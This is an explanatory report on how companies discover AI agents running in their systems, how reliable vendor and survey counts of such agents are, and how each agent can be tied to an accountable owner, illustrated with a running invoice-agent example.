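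## How discovery scans work and how much they find

Discovery tools find agents through the traces they leave in other systems, such as an entry in a builder's database, an OAuth grant or a program running on a laptop. These traces depend on where an agent runs, so a scan can find nearly every agent in one place and none in another. Nudge Security's *Shadow AI agent discovery methods compared* (2026) reviews the main methods and concludes that no single one covers everything. Nudge sells a tool that combines three of them (platform queries, identity records and a browser extension), so it has a reason to favour those, though it also lists their gaps.

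### Asking the platforms

The most direct method is to retrieve each agent platform's own list of agents. A scanner does this through the platform's API, the interface a product offers to other programs. Microsoft's security product, Defender, does this for Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, Defender detects all the custom agents in a company's tenant (its own area of Microsoft's cloud) once the company has the right licences and has switched the feature on.

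The claim of "all" is believable here, because a platform has to store an agent's configuration to run it. Nudge's tool collects each agent's name, creator, creation date, status and components from these records. If the security team at Ana's company connected a scanner to the no-code builder, the invoice agent would appear on the list with Ana as its creator, but perhaps without Carla as its owner.

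The method fails if nobody has connected the platform, or if the platform has no public API. Nudge thinks most shadow agents are on such platforms. The method also fails when employees sign up privately. kenhuangus notes that agents on workflow tools often run under a personal or unmanaged account, with whatever credentials the employee has pasted in. If Ana had built her agent that way, the company's account with the builder would not show it.

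A platform's list can also be too long, because it may include unfinished drafts and agents that nobody has used for a year. Nudge warns of "agent-washing", which blurs the line between agents and ordinary automation. If a builder calls a fixed rule such as "forward every invoice to accounts" an "agent", a scanner will probably count it, even though the rule doesn't use a model to make decisions.

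### Reading identity records

A scanner can also find agents through the access they need. It reads the OAuth grants, service accounts and API keys recorded in a company's systems and picks out those that seem to belong to AI software. Each OAuth grant shows who authorised it and what it permits. Nudge calls this the richest source of information for governing agents.

For the invoice agent, the accounting system would show a grant from Ana's account to the builder, with permission to create payments. The grant is a strong lead, but it doesn't prove that an agent exists. It would look much the same if Ana had made ten agents in the builder, or had connected it without making any. A tool that counts grants can report too many agents or too few. Whether an application uses AI is also a guess based on its name.

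Identity records are least useful for agents that borrow a person's login or a team's shared key. Nudge says that many agents inside business applications never create credentials of their own, so this kind of scan can't find them.

Nudge also sensibly suggests working backwards from the most sensitive systems before attempting a broad sweep. Ana's company could start with the accounting system and check every grant that allows payments. That list should be fairly short, and it would lead to Ana even if the security team had never heard of the builder.

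### Sensors on laptops and servers

Security companies sell sensors that run on endpoints (computers such as laptops and servers) and record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. To find agents, kenhuangus recommends looking for known agent software, code editor extensions, and configuration files that list MCP servers. A sensor can usually identify which machine an agent is on and who was logged in, which is good evidence of who uses the agent.

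Sensors are best at detecting products they were programmed to recognise. Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview* lists some that Defender can detect, including the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps, coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers. According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, the search covers only supported agents on devices the organisation has enrolled. An agent that an engineer wrote from scratch is harder to spot because, as kenhuangus points out, the sensor may record only that a Python script is running, which is routine on an engineer's laptop.

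Some agents run inside a container, an environment that keeps a project's software separate from the rest of the machine. kenhuangus describes a demonstration in which an engineer ran Claude Code in a container on a laptop. The agent could change a live code repository, but monitoring software on the laptop would have shown only that some container was running. This limit mainly affects Windows and Mac laptops, where containers run inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), though kenhuangus presents it as general. On a Linux server, software with full privileges can usually list the programs inside a container.

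CrowdStrike, one of the largest makers of endpoint sensors, seems to have run into the same problem. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in November that its sensor could now run inside the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic. In the press release for its agent security product, Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike promises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent across the enterprise", but in a blog post published the same day it limits the claim to supported computers.

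A sensor can count things that aren't agents. Microsoft's list includes Ollama, a program for running models locally, which may have no agent attached. A sensor can also count a coding agent that an employee installed, tried once and forgot.

None of this would help with the invoice agent. It runs on the builder's servers, so a sensor on Ana's laptop would record only a web browser.

### Network and browser signals

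A network monitor records which addresses a company's computers contact, when, and how much data they send. Regular traffic to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic suggests that something is using AI. Nudge says that traffic alone isn't enough to distinguish an agent from a person typing into a chatbot, and encryption normally hides the content. But kenhuangus argues that the size and rhythm of the requests are distinctive.

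kenhuangus also recommends comparing the traffic with the list of programs on each machine, and this seems the best use for it. If a laptop contacts a model every ten minutes all night, probably nobody is typing, and the endpoint sensor may show which program is responsible.

An agent that uses a model stored on the same machine may send no such traffic. The monitor would also miss the invoice agent, whose requests bypass the company's network. kenhuangus suggests that outbound traffic can also reveal agents in the cloud, but that works only if the company monitors the network they run on.

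Nudge's browser extension records when an employee creates, opens or lists an agent on a supported platform, even if the platform has no API. It can capture the agent's creator, components and permissions. If the company had installed such an extension before Ana built her agent, it would have had a record of the agent from the first day. Otherwise, it might get one the next time Ben opened the agent.

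The extension works only in browsers that the company manages, so it would miss an agent that Ana built at home. It also misses agents that programmers start without a browser. Simpler extensions record only website visits, and a tool that treated every visit as an agent would report an agent for everyone who had only looked at the builder.

### Scanning code and build pipelines

A scanner can search the shared repositories where programmers keep their code and the automated pipelines that test and build it. It looks for calls to model providers and for agent frameworks, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which are ready-made code for building agents. According to Nudge, this can find agents before they go into use. The repository's history normally records who made each change, so the creator is easy to identify.

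But code only shows what programmers wrote. The code in a repository may be an experiment that nobody ever ran or an agent that is running in forty places. Nudge adds that a code scan can't show which permissions an agent received once it went into use or who approved it. The scan also misses everything that people make in no-code tools, including the invoice agent.

Nudge covers two other methods that are less useful for finding unknown agents. Runtime monitoring records an agent's prompts and tool calls as it works. This reveals more about the agent's behaviour than any other method, but someone has to connect the agent to the monitoring first. Companies can also send suppliers questionnaires about the agents in the suppliers' products, but they have to trust the answers and won't hear about agents added later.

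### Merging records into one agent

Each method has large gaps, so vendors combine them. Microsoft lists cloud agents and those on laptops in one inventory. Okta combines endpoint agents found by CrowdStrike's sensor, agents from builder platforms such as Copilot Studio, and OAuth grants detected by its own browser plugin. A combined tool then has to identify which records describe the same agent. Okta doesn't explain in its announcement how its product does this.

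The difficulty is easy to see with the invoice agent. If Ana's company used every method, it might have these records:

| Source | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| No-code builder's list | Agent 7731, "Invoice helper", created by Ana |
| Accounting system | Grant from Ana to the builder: read purchase orders, create and approve payments |
| Mail system | Grant from Ana to the builder: read mail |
| Browser extension | Ana created "Invoice helper"; Ben and four others opened it |
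| Network monitor | Six laptops visited the builder's website |
| Endpoint sensor | Nothing |
| Code scan | Nothing |

A tool that counted each of the first four rows as an agent would report four agents, while one that counted an agent for each user would report six.

The tool can easily merge the builder's entry with the browser record if both contain the agent's number. The grants are harder to match because they identify Ana and the builder but no particular agent. The tool could assume that a grant belongs to whichever agent the same person made on the same platform. That works while Ana has only one agent there. If she builds another, say to book meeting rooms, the tool might attach the power to approve payments to the room-booking agent, or treat the two as one.

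A wrong merge is worse than a duplicate, which only wastes an analyst's time. The merge can hide an agent completely, and nobody will look for the agent because the inventory appears to cover it already. A tool should therefore keep doubtful matches separate and mark them as possible duplicates, even though this makes the total too high.

The total is even harder to interpret when agents start other agents. Suppose the invoice agent starts 20 sub-agents every night, one for each batch of invoices, and each runs for two minutes. A scan that takes a snapshot once an hour has about a 1 in 30 chance of catching any particular sub-agent. For short-lived agents, kenhuangus recommends monitoring that starts with the container. Continuous monitoring could catch every sub-agent, but after a month it would have recorded 600.

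Either number could mislead someone who wants to know how many agents need an owner. It would make more sense to count the invoice agent once, as a lasting configuration, and record its sub-agents as activity under that entry. The company should keep those records because an investigator tracing the €8,000 payment would want to know which sub-agent made it.

### The company with 18,000 agents

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, when it had approved 300. The figures come from CrowdStrike, whose president, Michael Sentonas, opened a conference keynote with them.

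It is unclear what CrowdStrike counted as an agent. The 18,000 included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which are coding tools that many people in a company may install separately. If each installation counted, a company with 6,000 programmers who each had three such tools would reach 18,000 with only a handful of products. In March, CrowdStrike said that its sensors had detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications across all its customers, but nearly 160 million installed or running instances of them.

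The 300 figure is just as ambiguous. If it counts approved products and the 18,000 counts copies, the two numbers aren't comparable, and most of the copies might be of approved products. Columbus says CrowdStrike would not disclose how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI. The published facts don't establish that this company had 17,700 agents it didn't know about and hadn't approved, though that may be true.

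CrowdStrike also told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it didn't identify. At that ratio, a customer with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than almost any Fortune 500 company. The ratio and the customer's total must measure different things, unless this customer had exceptionally few agents for its size.

Even on the most sceptical reading, the company had a lot of agent software on its machines, and its approval process had dealt with only a small number of items, whatever was being counted. That is a good reason to scan. But the figures come from one customer, which the seller picked for a product launch, so the ratio is a poor guide to what other companies would find. The scan also covered endpoints, so the 18,000 would not include an agent like Ana's, which runs on a supplier's servers.

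### What the surveys measured

Most of the other figures come from surveys of what executives and security staff believe about their agents. These surveys are useful, but respondents can't report agents they don't know about.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that promotes good practice in computer security, ran one of the most detailed surveys. It collected 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and CSA's analysts handled the results. Only 21% of the organisations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents.

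According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), besides the 21% that updated their records in real time, another 32% had records that they updated less often, so about half had some kind of list. A further 32% planned to make one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. These answers don't show how complete the lists were. A company could truthfully place itself among the 21% if it continuously updated a list from one platform but knew nothing about any other.

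The same survey found that 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system across all environments". Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do it at all and 16% were unsure. The share that could reliably name a person is probably below 28%, because tracing an action to a system also counts. Ana's company, for example, might answer yes even if it could trace the €8,000 payment only to the no-code builder.

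CSA's later survey, from January 2026, had 418 responses. Token Security, which sells agent discovery software, paid for this survey and helped write the questions. 68% of respondents said they had high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% reported discovering previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half said both. The unknown agents were most often found in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%).

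The discoveries may be compatible with respondents' confidence, although CSA says they contradict it. A team that bought a scanner last summer, found 40 unknown agents and dealt with them has some reason to feel more confident now. CSA's headline also says that 82% "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported discovering them, and an agent is no longer unknown once someone has discovered it. Some of the remaining 18% may have found nothing because they never looked.

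Two other surveys asked more directly about completeness. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence and found that 47% could not reliably inventory all the agents they had deployed, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Okta surveyed 306 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and found that 47% were confident they could identify every agent. The percentages match by coincidence, as they count opposite answers. Together, the surveys suggest that roughly half of security leaders doubt their lists of agents are complete, and those who are confident may be wrong.

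Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, produced a more widely quoted number. It announced in February that large firms in the US and UK had deployed three million agents and that 47% of them were "not actively monitored and not secured". CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives the unmonitored share as 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares, but neither account explains the difference.

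The three million is an extrapolation. The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 IT executives and practitioners in December 2025, and the firms had a mean of 36.9 agents each. Gravitee applied that to every company with at least 250 employees in the two countries:

36.9 × (77,000 + 8,250) ≈ 3.1 million

A few firms with very large numbers of agents could have raised the mean, and any difference between the sample and ordinary companies also skews the total. Respondents could report only the agents they knew about, so Gravitee's figures cover agents that companies know about but don't monitor, which is a separate problem from failing to find them.

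By June the total had more than doubled, to 7,239,650, according to *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell says respondents reported this number, but 750 firms would need an average of nearly 10,000 agents each to reach it, so Gravitee probably extrapolated again. Companies were surely adding agents quickly, but some of the increase may come from firms counting more carefully or calling more of their software "agents".

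What counts as one agent affects the results of all these surveys. In the Cequence survey, more than 43% of organisations reported between 6 and 20 "distinct active agents", and nearly 40% reported more than 20. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with 18,000 at one company unless CrowdStrike counted copies or most companies know about only a tiny fraction of their agents. Surveys can't settle which explanation is right, because that would require measuring how much a scan misses.

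### Estimating what a scan missed

A buyer most needs to know a scanner's recall, the share of existing agents that it finds, but also how many of its entries are false positives, meaning things that aren't agents. Nudge's guide and CrowdStrike's launch announcements give neither figure. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, written by an analyst whose firm does business with technology companies, said after the launch that CrowdStrike's efficacy claims still needed to hold up in independent tests. CrowdStrike claims 99% efficacy at detecting attacks hidden in prompts, but that is a different task from finding agents.

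A company can estimate both figures for itself. The false positive rate is easier to estimate. An analyst draws 100 entries at random from the inventory and checks each by hand. If 30 are duplicates, unused installations or ordinary automation, roughly 30% of the whole list probably is too. The same check on the 18,000 would have answered most of the questions about that number.

To estimate a scan's recall, the company can plant agents of its own. Someone outside the scanning team builds 50 harmless agents in places where employees might build them, without telling the team. If the scan finds 40, its estimated recall is 80%. With only 50 planted agents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

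The average can also be misleading, because it depends on where the testers put the agents. Suppose they planted 20 in no-code builders, 20 directly on laptops and 10 inside containers, and the scan found 20, 18 and 2 of them. The overall result is again 40 out of 50, or 80%. But if half the company's real agents run in containers and the rest are split evenly between the other two places, the scan would find only about 58% of them. The separate results are more useful because they show the security team where to look next.

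Planted agents may also be easier to find than real ones. Testers tend to use company accounts and sensible names, while a shadow agent may run on a personal account with a borrowed key.

Another method compares two independent searches and needs no planted agents. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. For agents, the first search could be a browser extension and the second a survey that asks employees which agents they have built. Say the extension finds 120 agents, the survey finds 90, and 60 appear in both. The extension found 60 of the survey's 90, or two thirds, so its own 120 are probably about two thirds of the total. In general, if the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ agents and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

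*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

The two searches found 150 different agents between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

The estimate depends heavily on correct matching. If the company failed to match 10 of the 60 shared agents, *m* would fall to 50 and the estimate would rise to 216. The apparent number of missing agents would nearly double, from 30 to 56.

The searches also have to cover the same systems. An endpoint sensor and a no-code builder's own list cover different ones, so they would share almost no agents, and the formula would give an enormous, meaningless total.

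The estimate is more likely to be too low, and that error is harder to notice. The formula assumes that an agent's chance of being found in one search is independent of its chance in the other, but some agents are difficult to find by any method. If an employee builds an agent on a personal laptop and doesn't want the security team to know, both the browser extension and the survey miss it. If the company had 50 such agents, the estimate would still be 180, but the true total would be 230.

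## How an agent is tied to an accountable person

After finding an agent, the security team needs to identify the person accountable for it. The team can check an owner field, the record of which account created the agent, the grant that gave the agent access, the history of its code, or the tickets people wrote while working on it. Any of these can contain the wrong name, and some often contain no name.

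### Where a name can come from

The simplest way to identify an agent's owner is to look up a field that someone has filled in. Many companies keep a configuration management database, a central record of their computers and software, with an owner field for each entry. Cloud platforms also let staff attach an "owner" tag to the resources they create. Staff have to enter the name and update it whenever the owner changes. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, examined a company where staff didn't use the standard owner and team tags at all. An agent also needs an entry before anyone can record its owner. According to Microsoft's *Publish Discovered Agents to Agent Registry*, administrators can't assign an owner to an agent that is missing from the registry.

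A platform can record which account issued the create command instead of relying on people to type the information in. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, automatically writes a "createdBy" tag that nobody can edit. The tag covers only things created after the customer switched it on, and only in certain regions and services. These services include databases and virtual servers but not Bedrock, where companies run agents.

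The tag may not identify a person either. Staff and software often work in AWS through a role, a set of permissions that many users can take on, and the tag may then show only the role. Many companies also use a deployment pipeline, software that installs other software. The pipeline then appears as the creator of everything it installed, whoever asked for it.

Some automation records the creator of a resource as its owner. AWS has published a script that writes the user name of a server's creator into a tag called "Owner". If Ana's company did the same for agents, the invoice agent's owner would still be listed as "Ana" months after Carla took over. An empty tag might be better, because it would at least prompt someone to ask who owns the agent.

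An access grant shows whose authority an agent uses. In Microsoft's directory, a grant that covers one user records that user's identifier. When an administrator approves an application for everyone in the company, Microsoft leaves the user field empty, so the grants that reach the most people's data don't name a user. Even a grant that names a user doesn't identify the person accountable for the agent.

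Shared accounts make it harder to find the person accountable for an agent, because a shared account can be traced to a team at best. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity management for agents. Of the respondents, who could report more than one arrangement, 43% used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% let agents run under a person's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identities. The survey also found that 68% of organisations could not distinguish human activity from agent activity "very clearly". Baron's summary overstates this result by omitting "very", since some of those organisations may distinguish the two reasonably well.

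Code history is good evidence of who owns an agent that programmers wrote, though the answer depends on the measure used. Gilat and colleagues cite research in which most contributors to a piece of software had only reviewed other people's code changes. They also cite a finding that counting commits (saved changes) identifies different owners from counting lines of code.

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that its Copilot agent is listed as the author of the code it commits, with the person who gave it the task as co-author. A script that read only the author field would identify Copilot as responsible. According to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), GitHub's automatic release notes also credited Copilot alone for such changes until June, when they began naming the developer who had asked for them.

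### When the creator is no longer the owner

Most automatic records name an agent's creator because creation is a single event that a system can log. People usually hand over responsibility later, in a conversation or an email. When Ana handed the invoice agent to Carla, nothing changed in the builder, the accounting system or the grant.

This affects how a company looks for orphaned agents, which are agents still running after their owner has left or lost their account. Obsidian Security instead defines an agent as orphaned when the company disables its creator's account. Suppose Ana created an agent and Carla owns it. If Carla resigned and Ana stayed, nobody would be accountable for the agent, but a tool using Obsidian's definition would not flag it because Ana's account would still be active. If Ana resigned instead, the tool would report an orphan even though Carla was still in charge.

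The second alarm would still be useful, because the agent runs on Ana's credentials and Carla would need to replace them. Checking creators is also easy to automate. Obsidian recommends comparing the creators of all known agents with the company's directory of accounts and flagging a person's agents as soon as the company disables their account. This should catch the agents that never changed hands, which may well be most of them, but the company still needs a record of who took over the others.

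In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Without one, a departing employee's agents may keep running unless a colleague remembers to shut them down.

### Owners, sponsors and managers in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra Agent ID addresses part of the accountability problem by giving agents both technical owners and business sponsors. The person who knows why an invoice agent exists may not know how to manage its keys, and the IT specialist who manages them may not know whether the accounts department still needs the agent. Microsoft also defines a third role, the manager, who is above the agent in the company's hierarchy.

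| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the role | People or software | People or certain kinds of group | One person |
| Required | No | Yes, at least one | No |
| Can change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Can disable the agent's identity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can re-enable it | Yes | No | No |
| Can request access for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its user account |

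Under this scheme, Carla would be the invoice agent's sponsor, and someone in IT might be its owner. Microsoft's documentation used to say that a sponsor could enable an agent. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to that documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected this in September. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or an administrator to restore it. This restriction is sensible if the agent may be compromised, but it also gives Carla a reason to hesitate before disabling the agent when she isn't sure, especially if it has no owner, since that role is optional.

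An agent can meet the requirement for a sponsor without anyone choosing one. Simform, a software consultancy, points out that Copilot Studio now creates an Entra identity for every new agent and makes the agent's builder the default sponsor. Simform found no documented setting that lets a company change this default. Even if every agent has a sponsor, the records may therefore show only who built each one.

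Microsoft's documentation is also unclear about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Microsoft says in its governance overview that sponsorship passes automatically to the leaver's manager. Its instructions for administrators, however, describe the transfer as a task that an administrator selects when building a workflow for people who move or leave. According to Microsoft's reference for these workflows, the task works only if the directory lists a manager for the leaver. However, Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that a departing sponsor's agents transfer "silently" without the workflows.

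Simform takes the more pessimistic reading. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March to reconcile accounts, then leaves the company in September. If nobody set up the workflow, or if her manager field went blank when her department head left in June, the agent keeps running under her name after she leaves. A company can check which reading is right by creating a test employee, making that employee a sponsor and then closing the account.

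Ana's case is harder because she only changed departments. If the agent's transfer ran after the personnel department had updated her record, the agent would presumably go to her new manager, who has nothing to do with invoices.

Microsoft is also previewing policies that would find out-of-date entries without waiting for someone to leave. These include periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. It also describes an inactivity policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without use, disables its identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Reconfirmation matters more for an agent like Ana's, which is never idle long enough to trigger the inactivity policy.

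### A test of inferring owners from records

Tickets, code reviews and staff directories often contain the information that the owner field lacks. In November 2026, Gilat and colleagues at the security company Sola Security published a test of how well an AI system could find owners in such records. The test covered cloud resources such as databases, certificates and network gateways, not agents. It is still the best available evidence, because Gilat and colleagues found no peer-reviewed work that matches deployed cloud resources to people, and none of the commercial products they reviewed has a published evaluation method.

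They treat ownership as a set of people and teams, each connected to the resource by one of five patterns:

| Pattern | What the records show | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | The name appears on the resource or in its metadata, or a recorded action shows that this person or team created it | 1.0 |
| Direct work | They build, change, run or answer for the resource, or for the thing it exists for | 1.0 |
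| Indirect work | They do the same for something around it, such as the account it runs in | 0.5 |
| Relies on it | They use it, build on it or report problems with it | 0.25 |
| Peripheral | A weak link, such as a mention | 0.1 |

The weights change with the circumstances. If nobody does direct work on a resource, indirect work has a weight of 1.0. If the resource has a verified explicit owner, the weight of direct work drops to 0.75, indirect work to 0.25 and the weaker patterns to zero.

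Software identities and former employees can't be owners in this scheme. If a pipeline created a database, the investigator has to find the run that did it, then the commit or ticket behind that run, and then the people named there.

Sola's system first learns how the company keeps its records. AI agents propose rules, for instance that a certain tag names a code repository whose contributors work on the resource. Ordinary code then tests each rule on the company's data and keeps those that reliably lead to people. When the system investigates a resource, an agent works out what it belongs to and sends other agents to search for related records. For a component called "payments-api-prod-alb", they might search for tickets and code about the payments service. Code also checks that evidence supports each conclusion, and fixed rules, rather than the model, determine the confidence in each name.

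The researchers tried this on 100 resources of 50 types at one organisation, whose main directory lists 73 people. The system had access to 16,590 work tickets, 10,005 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 90 days of cloud activity logs. They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same model as the system's investigators. Claude Code had live access to the organisation's platforms but no preparation and no definition of an owner.

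Nobody had a correct list of owners to mark the answers against, so Gilat and colleagues used pooling, a method from search engine research. They combined the names that both systems proposed and had an AI model check the evidence for each name against the original records. The names that passed became the answer key, which contained 230 verified pairs of a person and a resource.

They then scored both systems with two measures:

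weighted recall = weight of the verified people a system found ÷ weight of all verified people in the pool

weighted precision = weight of the verified people it found ÷ (number of verified people it found + number of its names that were rejected)

The invoice agent shows how the scoring works. Ana created it, so she is an explicit owner with a weight of 1.0. Carla answers for it, which is direct work, but her weight is 0.75 because there is an explicit owner. Ben only uses it, so his weight is 0. A system that returned only Ana would have a weighted recall of 1 ÷ 1.75, or 57%, and a weighted precision of 100%. If it returned Ana, Carla and a former employee, its weighted recall would be 100% and its weighted precision 1.75 ÷ 3, or 58%.

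Sola's system reached 92.1% weighted recall and 86.6% weighted precision, compared with 54.8% and 77.4% for the general-purpose agent. A correct name with a weak connection lowers weighted precision, so the score isn't the share of names that were correct. Of the names that the checks either verified or rejected, they verified 198 of 210 (94%) from Sola's system and 130 of 140 (93%) from the general-purpose agent, so the two were about equally reliable when they named someone. Most of the rejected names, eight for each system, belonged to people who had left or whom the directories didn't list.

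Both systems almost always found a resource's explicit owner when it had one. The big difference was on resources without one, where Sola's system found 117 of the 123 people who worked on them directly and the general-purpose agent found 47. Tickets provided evidence for 65% of the owners that Sola's system found, code history for 46%, and the cloud activity log, which records who created or changed something, for only 18%. A log that went back further than 90 days might have provided evidence for more of them.

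Each system cost less than 70 cents per resource, not counting the one-off work of preparing Sola's. At that price, a company could afford to run such a search on every resource it has found.

### How far to trust the result

The pool contains only people whom at least one system found, so true recall may be lower than reported, as Gilat and colleagues acknowledge. The fish-counting method gives a rough idea of how much lower. Sola's system found 198 pairs and the general-purpose agent found 130, with 98 found by both. The estimated total is therefore 198 × 130 ÷ 98, or about 263 pairs, compared with 230 in the pool. With that total, the unweighted recall of Sola's system would fall from 86% to about 75%. The true figure could be lower still, because the systems ran on the same model and read many of the same records, so they probably missed some of the same people. If the missing people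 were mostly weak links, though, the weighted score would fall less.

The comparison also gave Sola's system an advantage, because its agents were told to consider every person named on a relevant ticket or code change. The general-purpose agent had to guess what "owner" meant and might reasonably have stopped after one or two names. A page of instructions for that agent might have closed part of the gap. The test shows that preparation helps, but not how much of the benefit requires Sola's design.

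The AI model that checked the evidence matched the researchers' labels on all 23 borderline cases they had labelled by hand, but they did no wider study of whether people would agree with it. The model checked only what the records showed, so a verified owner is someone the records connect with a resource, and that person may never have agreed to be accountable for it.

### What carries over to agents

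The method should work reasonably well for agents that programmers build and run in a company's cloud accounts, since these leave the same kinds of tickets and code. Agents made in a no-code builder leave much less evidence for it to use. Ana wrote no code and opened no ticket. The builder's list and the two grants all name her, and the only trace of Carla's role may be an email that no such system reads, so the system would probably return Ana with high confidence.

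Gilat and colleagues deliberately rank the person who built something no higher than the person who runs it. This works for deciding who should hear about a security flaw, because either person can fix it or pass the message on. It is less suitable for deciding who may shut an agent down, because the company needs one person with the authority to do so. It is best to treat an inferred owner as someone to ask. If Ana replies that Carla now runs the agent, and Carla confirms it, the company can list Carla as the owner in its inventory.

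The rule against naming software as an owner also works well for agents, and it may matter more for them than for databases. According to Microsoft's table of how agents get identities, an employee can consent to an outside agent, which then creates its own identity in the company's directory. The agent is then the "creator", but the useful name is that of the employee who consented. Entra applies the same rule to sponsors, but not to technical owners.

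### Owners who are accountable only on paper

A company can name a person for every agent and still have nobody who can control them. The named person may not know what the agent does, or may lack the time to watch it or the power to stop it. Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones said that organisations struggle to keep people overseeing every agent and its decisions, even though regulators hold the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for it.

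The automatic methods seem likely to produce owners of this kind. Ana could become a sponsor without knowing the role existed. A manager could inherit a dozen agents from someone who resigned. If a group of 30 people sponsors an agent, each may assume someone else is checking it. Even a conscientious sponsor may not have enough time. Spending half an hour a quarter on each of 40 agents would take 80 hours a year, or two full working weeks.

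A sponsor's lack of knowledge about an agent matters most during an incident. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* makes sponsors responsible for deciding whether an agent's behaviour is expected and whether to suspend it. A sponsor who took over an invoice agent last week wouldn't know which of its payments were unusual.

Only 29% of the respondents in Baron's survey were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and another 35% were moderately confident. The team that decides how agents get access varied between organisations. Security was in charge at 28% of them, developers at 21% and IT at 19%, and 9% had no clear owner.

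*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent's owner as whoever keeps it running and can stop it, and calls for every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down. The paper distinguishes ownership from the agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for someone and can come from a different party. For instance, the company behind the no-code builder could stop the invoice agent from running, while Ana could withdraw the authority it borrows from her. By this definition, a person who can't stop the agent isn't its owner, even if the inventory lists them as one.

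That is a good standard, although the definition doesn't give anyone more time or knowledge, and a company should check that its agents meet it. Simform reports that Copilot Studio agents rely fully on their Entra identity only when they run in Microsoft Teams. Elsewhere they may reach other systems by an older route, so it is worth testing whether disabling the identity stops them.

Microsoft partly addresses sponsors' shortage of time by letting agents receive access in packages with an expiry date. If the sponsor ignores the reminders, the access lapses, and the neglected agent stops working instead of running for years. This seems better than relying on sponsors to be vigilant, but it covers only access granted this way, and a busy sponsor can request an extension without checking what the agent does.

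Even a poorly informed owner is arguably better than none. The new manager may not understand the invoice agent but probably knows who does, which could save an incident team an hour of phone calls. The harm comes when the company treats a completed owner field as proof of supervision and stops checking.

A company could easily test whether named owners are accountable in practice by picking 20 agents at random and phoning their owners. It could ask each owner what the agent does and what would break if it stopped, then ask them to switch it off for five minutes at a quiet time. The share of owners who can do all three would be a better measure of accountability than the share of agents with a named owner. Carla would probably pass, but Ana, whose name is on all the automatic records, might struggle to say which suppliers would go unpaid.

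## Who is responsible when one agent acts for several users

An inventory entry that leads to Carla doesn't show who asked for the €8,000 payment or whose authority the agent used to make it. When an agent has only one user, these are usually the same person, but Ana shared her agent with five colleagues, so they may be different people.

### What the log shows in five arrangements

An investigator would probably start with the accounting system's log, because the payment happened there. That log may contain the name of the requester or of the person whose authority the agent used. It rarely lists the creator or owner, but if it identifies the agent, the company can look both up in its inventory. The table shows what an investigator could expect to learn from ordinary logs and an accurate inventory.

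| Arrangement | Name in the accounting log | Requester | Authority | Creator and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Ben's own access | Ben, sometimes with the agent | Probably Ben | Ben | Only if the log identifies the agent |
| A shared agent uses Ana's credentials | Ana | Not from this log | Ana | Only if the log identifies the agent |
| The agent has its own account | The agent | Not from this log | Whoever approved the account | Yes |
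| Several people instruct the agent in one conversation | Whichever account the agent used | One of them at most | The holder of that account | Only if the log identifies the agent |
| One agent passes work to another | Often only the last agent | No | Often not | For the last agent only |

An agent that uses Ben's own access is the easiest to investigate, because Ben is both the requester and the source of the authority. But if he gave the agent his password, its payments would look the same in the log as the ones he made by hand. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Thakker would identify both the agent and Ben in each request, much as South proposes.

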